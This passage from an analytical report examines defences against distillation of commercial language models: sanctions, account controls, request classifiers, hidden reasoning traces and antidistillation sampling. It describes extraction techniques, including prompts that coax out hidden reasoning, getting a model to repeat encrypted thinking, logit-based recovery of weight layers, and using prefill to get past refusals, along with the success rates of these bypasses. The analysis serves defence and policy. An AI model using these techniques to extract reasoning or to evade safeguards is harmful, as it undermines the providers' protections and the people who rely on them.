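Congress was closer to acting on chips. In early December, congressional leaders agreed that the annual defence bill, which had not yet passed, would include three bills restricting chips and chipmaking equipment, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

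The only new restriction already in force also targets computing power. Since 19 November, Commerce has required licences for certain overseas data centres that provide large amounts of advanced computing to companies headquartered in China. Some existing providers need permission by 17 February 2027 to continue, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that efforts against distillation will probably affect Chinese laboratories sooner, because they hinder the later training stages that produce intermediate releases. Limits on computing would do more damage to the large training runs behind new flagship models.

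Reuters has some evidence of the earlier effect, from one unnamed person. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that person's claim that increasingly effective safeguards against distillation were part of the reason Zhipu missed its November target for GLM-5.5. The person credits the safeguards, not the terms of use.

### The case for sanctions

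CNAS wants the government to penalise extractors and the intermediaries that serve them. One possible tool is the Commerce Department's Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods and technology. But CNAS points out that Commerce doesn't currently treat answering prompts through an API as a controlled export, so a listed company could still lawfully be a customer of an American model provider.

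CNAS recommends a presidential order under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the usual legal basis for US sanctions. The order would first require American companies to stop providing AI services to named Chinese developers. Intermediaries behind documented extraction campaigns would face full blocking sanctions, which freeze assets and cut a business off from the US financial system. If the developers continued, they would face blocking sanctions too. Just Security has published a similar proposal for phased escalation.

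Sanctions rules already apply to AI services, including API access, according to Legal 500's *Artificial Intelligence And OFAC Sanctions* (2026), so the government wouldn't need a special sanctions regime for AI.

A ban on services alone would add little against a company that Anthropic already refuses to serve. It would mainly affect cloud companies and routers, which have less reason to turn customers away. Blocking sanctions would be more serious because they would also threaten an extractor's other business.

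### What deterrence would require

For a company that weighs only money, a penalty deters extraction if

p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × F > G

Here p₁ is the chance that someone traces the campaign to the company, p₂ is the chance that a court or agency can then reach it, and p₃ is the chance that the case succeeds. F is the size of the penalty and G is what the company gains from extraction. If the three chances were 50%, 10% and 40%, the chance of punishment would be 2%, and deterring a $10 million gain would take a penalty above $500 million. If p₂ rose to 100%, a penalty above $50 million would be enough.

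Attribution is hard because each provider sees only part of an extraction campaign. CNAS gives the example of an extractor that buys access to the same OpenAI model through OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon. Amazon promises customers that it won't share their prompts or outputs with model developers. Companies also worry that sharing information about customers could break antitrust or privacy law. CNAS wants the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission to clarify what companies may share, and the National Security Agency to help identify the people behind anonymous accounts.

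It also proposes a shared database of hashes, which are short codes calculated from suspicious prompts, so that companies can compare the prompts without revealing their text. An ordinary hash changes completely when one word changes, so this would work only with hashes designed to match similar prompts.

Even a confident attribution may not satisfy a court. OpenAI linked part of one campaign to people associated with Moonshot. That link is enough to close accounts, but it doesn't show who directed the work. Moonshot has denied that distillation improved its Kimi K3 model and credits changes to the architecture.

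Reaching the defendant is probably the weakest part of a lawsuit. In December 2024 Microsoft sued the operators of a service that resold stolen access to OpenAI models hosted on Microsoft's cloud. CNAS reports that the named defendants were in Hong Kong, Vietnam, Iran and the United Kingdom, and warns that such businesses can reappear under new names. Tremblay, writing about Chinese state-sponsored hacking, finds that criminal charges for computer misuse and wire fraud face similar jurisdictional problems.

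Sanctions avoid much of this problem because the government can order American businesses and banks to stop dealing with the company without taking it to court. But a sanction only hurts a company if it takes away something the company still has. Commerce put Zhipu on the Entity List in January 2025, and in September 2026 Anthropic still named it among the companies behind unauthorised distillation. Listing Zhipu again would change nothing, so a new penalty would have to threaten its access to banks, customers or computing power.

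## Do identity checks, quotas and account bans raise the price?

Account controls raise the price of extraction most when each new account is expensive and yields few exchanges before the provider closes it. In the cost model above, accounts add a/n to the cost of each exchange, where a is the price of an account and n is the number of exchanges it yields. We can write n as c × d, where c is the number of exchanges allowed per day and d is the number of days the account stays open. Identity checks raise a, quotas lower c, and bans lower d.

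### Identity and payment checks

A provider can ask a new customer for a phone number, a payment card, an identity document or proof that a company exists. Phone checks are probably the easiest to pass in bulk, and researchers have measured the price of phone-verified accounts on other platforms. For *Dialing Back Abuse on Phone Verified Accounts* (2014), Thomas, Iatskiv and colleagues bought 4,695 phone-verified Google accounts from underground sellers. The sellers relied heavily on free internet phone numbers, and account prices fell by 30 to 40% until Google penalised the carriers that the sellers abused most.

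More recent prices are also low. The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which University of Cambridge researchers launched in December 2025, tracks what sellers charge to verify a fake account by text message. Over the year to July 2025, the average price was $0.26 for an American number, $0.10 for a British one and $4.93 for a Japanese one.

These prices are best treated as a minimum for AI accounts, because most of the platforms in these studies are free to use and a seller needed little more than a phone number. An account that sends thousands of paid requests to Claude also needs a working payment method and may face further checks. A phone check alone would add little to the cost of extraction. In the campaigns Anthropic exposed, the average account made 667 exchanges. Spread over that many, $0.26 would add 0.04 cents to an exchange that costs 5.5 cents, and even the Japanese price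 would add only 0.7 cents.

Payment checks can raise an extractor's costs, especially if the provider limits how many accounts can share a card. Requiring identity documents should raise them further, because the extractor has to forge the documents or pay real people to lend their names. But none of these checks shows who is writing the prompts, so a verified person can still open an account and hand it over.

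By the time it exposed the three campaigns in February 2026, Anthropic had tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which it called the most commonly exploited routes for fraudulent accounts. It didn't say why fraudsters favoured them, but programmes like these often come with free credit or higher limits. At the example's prices, $500 of credit would pay for about 9,000 exchanges, so a fraudster who obtained it cheaply would be extracting at the provider's expense. Stricter checks remove that subsidy, but they also burden students and new companies, the customers least likely to have a long payment history or much paperwork.

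Providers can reduce this burden on established customers by focusing on new accounts. Anthropic did this with its restrictions on editing conversations, because it sees the highest concentration of distillation abuse in new accounts. If other providers follow, older accounts will presumably become more valuable to extractors, who will have to buy them or open their own well in advance.

### Why low quotas are a blunt tool

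An extractor that wants N exchanges in T days needs N/(c × T) accounts. Anthropic doesn't say how long MiniMax's campaign lasted, so suppose its 13 million exchanges took 60 days, or about 217,000 a day. The table compares the cost of the accounts with the cost of the exchanges, which is $715,000 at the example's prices.

| Daily limit per account | Accounts needed | Cost at $1 per account | Cost at $50 per account |
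|---|---|---|---|
| 200 exchanges | about 1,100 | $1,100 (0.2% of the query bill) | $54,000 (8%) |
| 20 exchanges | about 10,800 | $10,800 (1.5%) | $542,000 (76%) |

An extractor needs ten times as many accounts if the quota is cut to a tenth. If accounts cost $1 each, the extractor would barely notice. At $50 each, the lower quota adds almost half a million dollars, but it would also make the service useless to many honest customers. A coding agent calls the model at each step of a task and could use up 20 exchanges in a few minutes.

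Some extractors already have enough accounts to work within the lower limit. Anthropic found a single proxy network running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. At 20 exchanges per account, those accounts could send 400,000 exchanges a day, enough to repeat MiniMax's campaign in 33 days.

A strict quota would affect some campaigns much more than others. The average of 667 exchanges per account is 11 a day over 60 days, which is below the lower limit. But Moonshot sent over 3.4 million exchanges through what Anthropic describes as hundreds of accounts. Even with nearly a thousand accounts, that averages about 3,400 exchanges each, or 57 a day over the same period. Under a limit of 20 a day, Moonshot would have needed roughly three times as many accounts, or an even larger multiple if it had started with fewer.

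Bans make quotas more effective because the extractor has to replace each banned account to continue the campaign. At 200 exchanges a day, an account that lasts ten days yields 2,000 exchanges, so MiniMax would have needed 6,500 accounts over the campaign, or 32,500 if each lasted two days. Bans raise the extractor's costs without changing the limit for honest customers, as long as the provider bans the right accounts.

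### Proof-of-work

A proof-of-work scheme makes the user's computer solve a puzzle before it receives a reply. The puzzle takes computing time to solve but almost none to check. In *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (2022), Dziedzic, Kaleem and colleagues set the puzzle's difficulty according to how much information each query revealed about the model. They reported that this could increase an attacker's computing effort by up to 100 times, while regular users' effort at most doubled.

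Those results came from image classifiers, which are small and cheap to query. A long answer from a language model already costs several cents, so only a very hard puzzle would add much to the price. If an hour on one processor core costs four cents, a ten-second puzzle would add about 0.01 cents to a 5.5-cent exchange. Doubling the price would take almost an hour and a half of processor time for every reply.

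Honest customers would have to do the same work unless the provider could tell their requests from an extractor's. That is harder with language models than in the 2022 experiments, because an extractor's prompt can look exactly like a customer's. A provider that could tell them apart would also have simpler options, such as blocking the extractor. Proof-of-work seems more useful for free services, where users don't pay and the puzzle is the only burden on them.

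### Finding accounts that belong together

Four patterns are especially useful for detecting a coordinated campaign:

- Repeated structure. Thousands of prompts follow the same template with a few details changed.
- Narrow targets. The traffic concentrates on a few skills that are valuable for training, such as coding with tools.
- Shared payments. Supposedly unrelated customers use the same card or payment account.
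- Synchronised timing. Accounts start, stop or change subject together.

Anthropic saw identical usage patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing across accounts in DeepSeek's traffic. It interpreted this as load balancing, with software spreading the work across accounts to get more requests through and avoid detection. Spreading the work made each account less conspicuous, but the similarities between accounts were evidence that they belonged together.

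Each pattern also has innocent explanations. Employees of one company share a payment card, and students in one class may send similar prompts at the same hour. A customer-service product sends highly repetitive requests about a narrow subject all day. Researchers who test models look most like extractors, because they also send large, systematic sets of difficult questions.

Combining several signals makes it easier to tell whether accounts are linked. Suppose the odds that two accounts belong to the same extraction network start at 1 to 10,000. Suppose also that a shared card is 100 times as common among linked accounts as among others, matching templates are 50 times as common, and synchronised timing is 20 times as common. If these signals were independent, finding all three would multiply the odds by 100,000, to 10 to 1 in favour. With only the card and the templates, the odds would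 still be 2 to 1 against. But the signals often aren't independent. A company running one product through several accounts could show all three, so the provider also needs evidence about what the traffic is for.

Account records can help identify who is behind an extraction campaign. Anthropic traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers through request metadata, the technical information that accompanies a prompt. Moonshot used several kinds of account, which made its campaign harder to recognise as one operation, but the metadata matched public profiles of its senior staff. For MiniMax, the timing of the traffic matched the company's public product plans.

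Extractors can hide some patterns, but detection still adds friction by forcing them to do so. Separate payment methods make accounts more expensive, more varied prompts take more work to prepare, and spreading requests out over time slows collection. Mixing extraction with unrelated customer requests, as the network of 20,000 accounts did, requires a supply of those requests.

A ban can also make some of the material an extractor has already collected unusable. On Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, only the account that created an encrypted block of reasoning, or a linked account, can use it in a later request. Anthropic says this makes it harder for distillers to move collected transcripts to new accounts after a ban. This restriction affects only reasoning that is still encrypted, so an extractor can keep ordinary answers and train on them after a ban.

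Bans cost the provider money too. According to The Tribune, Anthropic says it has turned away significant revenue and trillions of tokens of traffic from malicious networks. At the example's prices, a trillion tokens would bring in $5 million if they were all input, or about $18 million with the example's mix of input and output, before any discounts. A provider under more financial pressure might be slower to give up that revenue.

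### Google's Gemini case

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (February 2026) reported an extraction campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at the reasoning of Gemini, Google's main language model. The campaign was closer in size to DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges with Claude than to the millions Anthropic attributed to Moonshot and MiniMax. Google normally shows users only a summary of Gemini's reasoning. The prompts told Gemini to think in the language of the user's question, and Google counted this as an attempt to make it output its full reasoning. Google inferred from the breadth of the questions that someone wanted to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English.

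Google says its systems recognised the attack in real time and protected the internal reasoning traces. It also blocked the associated accounts, according to Android Authority. Google doesn't give the number of accounts or the length of the campaign, so we can't work out how heavily each account was used or whether a quota would have mattered. Google says its response "lowered the risk" of the attack, which is a weaker claim than having stopped it.

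The campaign of 100,000 prompts was small enough to get around most account controls cheaply. At 5.5 cents per exchange, it would cost $5,500, and ten accounts limited to 200 prompts a day each could finish it in 50 days. The instruction about language that the prompts shared was probably a better clue than their volume. Google also says the extraction attempts it has seen came from private companies and researchers around the world, so a provider that watches only for large Chinese campaigns would miss some of them.

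### Screening individual requests

Anthropic also checks individual requests with a two-stage classifier that sorts them into suspicious and harmless. Anthropic says the classifier wrongly flags fewer than 0.1% of harmless requests. According to The Straits Times, the company considers it roughly as robust as the safeguards that prevent Claude from helping to build biological weapons.

Anthropic described two-stage screening in its account of those weapons safeguards. The first stage uses little compute and checks every exchange using the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text). It passes anything suspicious to a more accurate classifier, which uses more compute and examines the prompt and reply together. The first stage can raise many false alarms because an alarm leads only to another check.

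If the first stage flags 5% of harmless requests and the second wrongly confirms 2% of those, the combined false-positive rate is 5% × 2% = 0.1%. The second classifier, which takes more compute, runs on only about 5% of the traffic. But both stages have to catch an extraction request, so if each catches 95% of what reaches it, the whole system catches about 90%.

The system that screens for weapons requests refused 0.05% of harmless queries over a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic and needed about 1% more computing power. These figures don't carry over to distillation, because a request for help with a weapon is often recognisable by itself, whereas a request to analyse some data may be ordinary work or one of 50,000 training examples. Screening requests one at a time should work best when the prompt openly asks for the model's reasoning.

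A low false-positive rate can still produce mostly false alarms if extraction is rare. Let π be the share of requests that are extraction, t the share of those that the classifier catches, and f the false-positive rate. The share of flags that are correct is

tπ / (tπ + f(1 − π))

The table assumes 100 million requests, a detection rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

| Share that is extraction | Extraction requests caught | Honest requests flagged | Flags that are correct |
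|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 450,000 | 99,500 | 82% |
| 0.1% | 90,000 | 99,900 | 47% |
| 0.01% | 9,000 | 99,990 | 8% |

The amount of extraction varies between the rows, but the number of honest requests flagged hardly changes. If deterrence works and extractors leave, honest customers make up a larger share of the people the classifier stops, even though it is no less accurate.

A provider's flags are more likely to be correct among accounts where extraction is more common. Suppose extraction makes up 0.1% of all requests, and new accounts send 5% of all requests but 80% of the extraction requests. About 94% of flags on new accounts would be correct, compared with 16% on older ones. This supports blocking new accounts more readily and requiring more evidence before acting against established customers.

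Counting flags per account also helps. Over a thousand requests, an honest account would get about one false flag on average, while an account used only for extraction would get about 900 flags. Banning an account after one flag would be reckless, but waiting for a hundred would usually be safe. Repeated flags aren't always independent evidence, though, because some customers' normal work looks suspicious. An engineer testing a machine-learning product, for example, may trigger the same false alarm every day.

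How many mistakes a provider can tolerate depends partly on what it does with flagged requests. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it secretly altered replies to suspected distillation requests. Researchers objected that this could distort their evaluations, and Anthropic apologised (WinBuzzer, 2026). It now visibly sends those requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Honest users can see when they have been flagged by mistake, but extractors can also see which of their prompts were flagged and adjust them.

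### Charging for blocked requests

Anthropic began charging for some blocked requests on 24 September 2026 to make repeated attempts more expensive, according to Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs*. If blocked requests were free, an extractor could keep trying variations until one got through. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a help page for developers, lists the categories of blocked request that the company bills for even when the model has produced no output. Two concern extraction: requests that could help develop a competing model and requests meant to make Claude write out its internal reasoning. The company also bills for requests blocked for biological risks.

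This charge is smaller than it may sound. Anthropic bills the request at the model's normal rates, but a request blocked before any output contains only input tokens. In the worked example, input costs 0.5 cents and output costs 5 cents. The earlier calculation, in which blocking 90% of queries made each success ten times as expensive, assumed that a blocked query cost as much as an answered one. With a block rate of b and a charge for input only, the cost of a successful exchange in cents is

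5.5 + 0.5 × b/(1 − b)

| Share blocked | Cost per successful exchange | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6 cents | 9% |
| 90% | 10 cents | 82% |
| 99% | 55 cents | 900% |

The charge therefore matters only when the classifier blocks nearly everything. It also does little to deter someone searching for one prompt that works, because 10,000 short attempts would cost $50. The same search would cost $5,000 if each attempt included 100,000 tokens of earlier conversation.

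Blocked requests also count against the account's rate limits, which may hurt an extractor more than the charge does. If the classifier blocks 90% of an extractor's requests, an account allowed 200 a day gets only 20 useful replies. MiniMax would then have needed about 10,800 accounts instead of 1,100, the same number as if the provider had cut everyone's quota to 20, but most honest customers would keep nearly all of their 200. This holds only if the extractor keeps sending requests that the classifier recognises, and a skilled one would look for requests that it misses.

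Innocent customers sometimes pay for refusals too. With a 0.1% false-positive rate, about 100,000 of every 100 million requests would be blocked by mistake. These would cost customers only $500 in total if they were all as short as the one in the example, but the charges would be uneven. A coding agent that sends 200,000 tokens of context would incur a $1 charge for each refusal, and one that retries automatically could run up a bill before anyone noticed.

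Developers may also trigger the charge through ordinary design choices. Anthropic says that reasoning-extraction refusals often come from prompts that ask the model to fill in a scratchpad before answering or a reasoning field in structured output. Both are common ways to get better answers. If such an instruction is in a product's system prompt, which is sent with every request, the developer could be charged repeatedly for requests that return nothing. Anthropic recommends no fallback model for this category, so the developer has to rewrite the prompt.

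A developer can set up an automatic retry on another Claude model for requests flagged as helping a competitor build a model. The customer pays for both the refusal and the retry. Anthropic reduces repeated charges by remembering for about an hour which model answered, so later turns in the conversation can go straight to it.

Anthropic says it charges for blocked requests only in categories where it has measured few false positives, and it doesn't charge for cybersecurity requests blocked before any output. That limits the harm, but customers have to rely on Anthropic's own measurements, and Anthropic collects the money when its classifier blocks a legitimate request. Refunding established customers after a successful appeal would remove most of this unfairness while still charging an extractor that sends thousands of blocked requests.

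## Does showing less of the model's output make it harder to copy?

Account controls limit how many replies an extractor can collect. Providers have also reduced what an extractor can learn from each reply by withdrawing token probabilities, prefilled replies and raw reasoning traces. This makes a model harder to copy, but a student model that learns only from the visible output can still become very good.

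### Token probabilities

A language model generates each token by giving every token in its vocabulary a probability and then choosing one. Suppose a teacher model gives "large" a probability of 60% and "big" 30%, then chooses "large". A student model trained only on the text learns that choice, but the probabilities would also teach it that "big" was a good alternative. They provide this extra information at every position in the reply.

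An extractor could estimate hidden probabilities by repeating the prompt, but this is expensive. After n tries, the standard error of an estimated probability p is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

If a token has a 60% probability, it takes 96 tries to estimate that probability with a standard error of five percentage points, and this covers only one position. A 2,000-token reply has 2,000 positions, and repeated replies soon diverge. An extractor would normally give up on the probabilities and train on the text alone, which takes more examples but is how most supervised fine-tuning works.

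Providers had another reason to restrict probabilities. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, used them to recover part of a model's weights. The last layer of a language model multiplies an internal list of h numbers, g(x), by a fixed matrix W:

z = W × g(x)

Here x is the prompt and z is a list of scores, one for each token in the vocabulary, which the model converts into probabilities. GPT-4's vocabulary has about 100,000 tokens, but h is much smaller, between 4,096 and 8,192 in Meta's LLaMA models. Every list of scores is therefore a combination of the same h patterns. Someone who collects slightly more than h lists can find h by checking when each new list becomes a combination of earlier ones. The same calculation gives W, up to a linear transformation.

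No provider that Carlini and colleagues knew of returned whole lists of scores. But OpenAI's API showed the probabilities of the few most likely tokens and let users raise or lower the scores of tokens they chose. Together, these features let attackers reconstruct the lists. The attack recovered the last layer of two OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, for under $20, and the value of h for GPT-3.5 Turbo for under $200. OpenAI had approved the extraction in advance. Afterwards, OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive.

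One layer is far too little to run a copy of a model, so this parameter recovery did not threaten anyone's sales. It did show that providers have to consider what their features reveal in combination. Restricting probabilities also hurts honest developers, who use them to estimate a model's confidence and to send doubtful cases to a person.

### Prefilled replies

Prefill is the option to write the opening words of the model's reply. Honest developers mostly used it to control format, for example by starting a reply with the bracket that opens a block of structured data. An extractor could do the same to keep a large dataset uniform.

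Prefill had a more valuable use in training. A student model often goes wrong halfway through a problem, at a point the teacher would never have reached. The extractor could use prefill to make the teacher continue the student's unfinished attempt and show how to recover. A teacher that is only asked for help with the attempt may start again or comment on it, so the extractor gets less consistent examples and has to filter more.

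That is a small extra burden, and preventing extraction was probably not the only reason to remove prefill. People also used it to get past refusals, because a reply that begins by agreeing to a request tends to continue that way.

### Reasoning traces

Hiding the raw reasoning deprives the student model of much more. A trace includes the approaches that the teacher tried and abandoned, the checks it made and the point where it found a mistake. A summary may outline the successful approach but omit most of this. The loss should be greater in mathematics than in programming, where the answer is itself a long piece of work that the student can train on.

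Extractors want reasoning traces. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that Moonshot had tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's reasoning. The campaign that OpenAI disclosed in September, with activity dating back to the first week of July, also targeted hidden reasoning.

Providers justify hiding traces partly on safety grounds. OpenAI argues that a student model can learn a skill without inheriting the safeguards that limit how the teacher model uses it. Training on harmless outputs can be enough, because defenders and attackers use the same skills to find software flaws. Anthropic makes the same argument and gives Zhipu as an example, saying the company distilled the cyber capabilities of leading American models. According to The Tribune, the US Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence judged the resulting model, GLM-5.3, to be the most cyber-capable open-weight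 model so far. Hiding traces also serves the providers' commercial interests, so we can't tell from the policy which reason matters more to them.

### What summaries still teach

Anthropic has tested how much worse a student model performs when it is trained on summaries of the teacher's reasoning instead of the full reasoning. It trained a pretrained Claude model on work by Claude Opus 4.8, once with the full reasoning and once with summaries. It tested both versions on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source software projects, which a model solves by changing the code so that the project's tests pass. The version trained on full reasoning scored 80.4%, and the version trained on summaries scored 71.8%.

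The gap of 8.6 percentage points is 43 problems out of 500. The student with summaries failed 141 problems and the other failed 98, so hiding the reasoning led to 44% more failures. Chance in the selection of problems probably doesn't explain the gap, which is more than three times the standard error of the difference (about 2.7 points if we treat the two results as independent). This calculation ignores the fact that training the same model twice can also give different scores.

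The 71.8% shows that a model can solve most of these problems without ever having seen the teacher's exact reasoning. It doesn't show that the summaries taught it to do so, since a pretrained model already knows a great deal about programming. The share of the benefit that survives summarising depends on what the student would have scored after similar training without Opus 4.8's help. If that score is b, the share is

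(71.8 − b) / (80.4 − b)

| Score without the teacher (b) | Share of the teacher's benefit that survives |
|---|---|
| 20% | 86% |
| 40% | 79% |
| 60% | 58% |

A student model that starts with a low score can learn most of what the teacher can teach it from summaries and visible work, but when the student is already good, a larger share of the remaining benefit comes from the reasoning. The best-funded extractors have good models of their own, so hiding the reasoning may reduce their gains by a larger proportion than the two scores suggest.

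But the student was a Claude model, and an outside company's model might learn less from Claude's reasoning or depend on it more. Both versions included some account of the reasoning, so the experiment doesn't show how well a student would learn from answers and code alone. An extractor might also close part of the quality gap by paying for more queries to collect more summarised examples.

Later training could also change the gap. In OpenAI's similar experiment, which tested cybersecurity skills, the student trained on exact traces was ahead after reinforcement learning only at the highest computing budget. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* describes this as an inference budget, the computing power a student may use while answering. One plausible explanation is that exact traces teach a student to reason at length, which helps only if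 the budget lets it finish. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, doesn't mention the budget condition and reports that the student with exact traces did better after both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

These results fit Nathan Lambert's view that distilled data mainly gives a student model a better start. A developer that does a lot of reinforcement learning may recover some of what it lost when providers hid their models' reasoning.

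### How encrypted reasoning leaks

The contents of Anthropic's encrypted thinking blocks can leak because Claude has to read them to continue a conversation, and an extractor may get it to repeat them. In 2026, researchers recovered hidden reasoning from several providers' models, as the newsletter Weijin Research reported.

Anthropic has added three restrictions on how customers can use thinking blocks:

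- Unchanged context. Anthropic compares the system prompt, the list of tools and the earlier messages with those that produced the block, and the API returns an error if they differ.
- Account binding. If an unlinked account sends a block that another account created, the API drops the block and continues without an error. Anthropic automatically links accounts in the same parent organisation.
- Model limits. Older Claude models with weaker protections can't read reasoning from newer ones, according to KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques*. Otherwise, the strongest model's reasoning would be only as safe as the weakest model that could read it.

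Anthropic introduced the context check for new accounts first and has since extended it to every API account on its newest models.

| Claude models | Who faces the context check | Account binding |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2 | All API accounts | Yes |
| Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 | Accounts created since 31 August 2026 | Yes |
| Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 | Accounts created since 31 August 2026 | No |

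The check also covers customers who reach Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft's clouds, so an extractor can't avoid it by switching to one of them. Account binding also helps protect privacy, because reasoning can contain private information, and a stranger who finds a leaked transcript can't use Claude to read the reasoning in it.

OpenAI has made similar changes. According to OKDIARIO, GPT-6.2 ties reasoning to the conversation that produced it, and older models can no longer read that reasoning. If a customer rewrites an earlier message, the system discards the reasoning that followed. OpenAI also closed a route that could have exposed another user's encrypted reasoning, a flaw that put customers at risk as well as the company.

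### How much harder is it to get the reasoning out?

OpenAI tested its new protections using six models that adapted their attacks to the system's responses. Attempts to recover reasoning from an earlier request succeeded 54% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. OKDIARIO reports that the success rate for recovering reasoning from the current request fell from 22.9% to 0.9%.

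The next table shows the average cost of one success, which is the worked example's price of 5.5 cents per exchange divided by each of these success rates.

| Target of the attack | Cost per success, GPT-6 Astra | Cost per success, GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning from an earlier request | $0.10 | $27.50 |
| Reasoning from the current request | $0.24 | $6.11 |

An extractor would choose the cheaper route, so the price of a trace rises about 60-fold, from about 10 cents to $6.11. A million traces would cost about $6 million instead of $100,000. That is enough to matter even to a large company, although it could still be cheaper than paying experts to write out their reasoning.

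This calculation assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, but a real extractor would look for an approach that works and repeat it. If one approach succeeded half the time, the price would fall back to about 11 cents until OpenAI noticed. OpenAI also ran the tests itself, and they compare two models as well as two sets of safeguards. They are good evidence that known kinds of attack now mostly fail, but they don't rule out a new kind that works.

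### What developers lose

The context check causes problems for legitimate software that edits a conversation in progress, most often during long tasks. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so many coding agents replace the oldest part of a conversation with a summary, a process called compaction. Anthropic's system treats the summary as a changed history, and the API rejects the next request. Software that inserts reminders into earlier messages or changes the available tools partway through can have the same problem.

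Developers can get past the error by letting the API remove the old reasoning, but Anthropic warns that this can significantly increase output tokens and recommends it only as a stopgap. If each removal made Claude write 20,000 extra tokens, at $25 per million, it would cost 50 cents, and a long task with ten removals would cost $5 more. Claude also might not reach the same conclusions again.

Anthropic also offers replacements that run on its own servers. One summarises old messages and keeps the recent ones word for word, and another lets software add or remove tools without editing earlier messages. Both are still in beta. Leaving the conversation unedited can save money because the API can reuse more of the text it has already processed. For many developers, the main drawbacks will probably be the work of switching and greater dependence on Anthropic's tools. People who use Claude through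 Anthropic's own apps don't have to change anything.

Hiding reasoning also makes it harder for customers to supervise an agent. O'Shei argues that customers pay for reasoning tokens and need them to trace what went wrong in a complex task. He accepts that a model's written reasoning is not always reliable, but says it is often the first sign that an agent is going wrong. Customers can still see summaries and tool calls, and the provider can monitor the full reasoning. But a tool call may be the destructive action the customer wanted to prevent, and a summary may leave out the sentence that would have warned them. This is a serious drawback for companies that let agents work unattended. Providers could reduce it by showing full reasoning to vetted customers, but that would give extractors a strong reason to become vetted customers or bribe existing ones.

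### Did extraction from Claude fall by 90 to 99%?

The 90 to 99% fall that Anthropic announced on 12 October 2026 is an estimate for reasoning tokens only, according to the statement quoted in The Straits Times. It excludes final answers, records of tool use and grades.

Cutting reasoning tokens by 99% therefore doesn't reduce what a student can learn by the same proportion. In Anthropic's own experiment, the student trained on summaries saw none of the exact reasoning, a 100% cut, and scored 8.6 points lower. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* similarly calls quantity "a pretty crude way to measure impact".

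The figure also doesn't measure the effect of hiding reasoning by itself. According to The Tribune, Anthropic combined its controls on moving reasoning with the classifier and the restrictions on abusive accounts. If these three defences worked independently and equally well, each would have to stop only 54% of extraction for the total to reach 90%, or 78% for it to reach 99%. One very good defence could also produce the same total alone.

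Anthropic can count only the extraction it recognises, so the measured fall could be larger or smaller than the real one. Suppose it detected 100 units of extracted reasoning before the change and 5 afterwards, a measured fall of 95%. If it caught 80% of all extraction before the change but only 20% afterwards, because the remaining extractors were better at hiding, the true amount fell from 125 units to 25, or by 80%. Anthropic has also been improving its detection, which on its own would make the measured fall smaller than the real one.

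The evidence also covers a short period. Anthropic made its announcement six weeks after the cut-off date for new accounts and less than three weeks after it began charging for blocked requests, so extractors may not have had time to adapt. Anthropic says it has not yet met a highly sophisticated, persistent attempt to defeat the new protections. It also admits that it doesn't know how long they will hold against new techniques, Clubic reports. KultureGeek says internal and external teams tested the filters and that Anthropic fixed the weaknesses they found. That makes an easy bypass less likely, but a company that keeps trying for months might find weaknesses that a test with a fixed budget missed.

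Even an accurate figure for Claude wouldn't show that extraction fell overall. KultureGeek points out that distillers may have moved to other providers, and that Anthropic's measurements are not an independent audit. OpenAI reported in November that it was acting against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts each week, and that the pace had risen markedly over the summer. Most of the summer came before Anthropic's new checks, so they can't have caused that rise, but OpenAI's report does show that distillers had other targets.

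A better test would measure the effect on the student models. The only outside evidence of that is the account of the unnamed person who partly blamed safeguards against distillation for Zhipu's delay with GLM-5.5. This fits Anthropic's claim, but the delay had other causes, and one person's account isn't enough to tell how much the safeguards contributed. With the provider's permission, an outside team could get a more useful figure by sending the model the same number of queries under the old protections and the new ones, training a student on each set of outputs, and comparing the two students.

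## Can outputs be altered so that they are less useful for training?

Providers can change the wording of replies so that a student model learns less from them, but the methods researchers have tested lose most of their effect when the extractor cleans the replies, buys more of them or keeps training afterwards. This approach, called output perturbation, leaves no part of the reply out, unlike hiding the reasoning.

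### How antidistillation sampling works

The best-known method comes from *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025). Several tokens are often acceptable at the same point in a reply, so the provider can raise the probability of those that would make a student model trained on them perform worse.

The provider doesn't know which model the extractor is training, so it uses a small model of its own as a stand-in, the proxy student. It measures the proxy's loss on a set of problems, meaning how badly the proxy does, and calculates g, the change to the proxy's weights that would raise the loss fastest. It then makes two copies of the proxy. One moves a small step ε in the direction of g and gets slightly worse, while the other moves the same distance the opposite way and gets slightly better. Each candidate token receives a score:

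Δ̂(· | x₁:ₜ) = [log p(· | x₁:ₜ; θ_P + εg) − log p(· | x₁:ₜ; θ_P − εg)] / 2ε

Here x₁:ₜ is the text so far, the dot stands for any candidate for the next token, and θ_P is the proxy's weights. The score is positive if the worse copy assigns the token a higher probability than the better copy does, and training on such a token would push a student towards the worse copy. Comparing the two copies scores every token in the vocabulary at once. The scores are nearly the same as the provider would get by training the proxy on each token separately and testing it each time, which would be far too slow.

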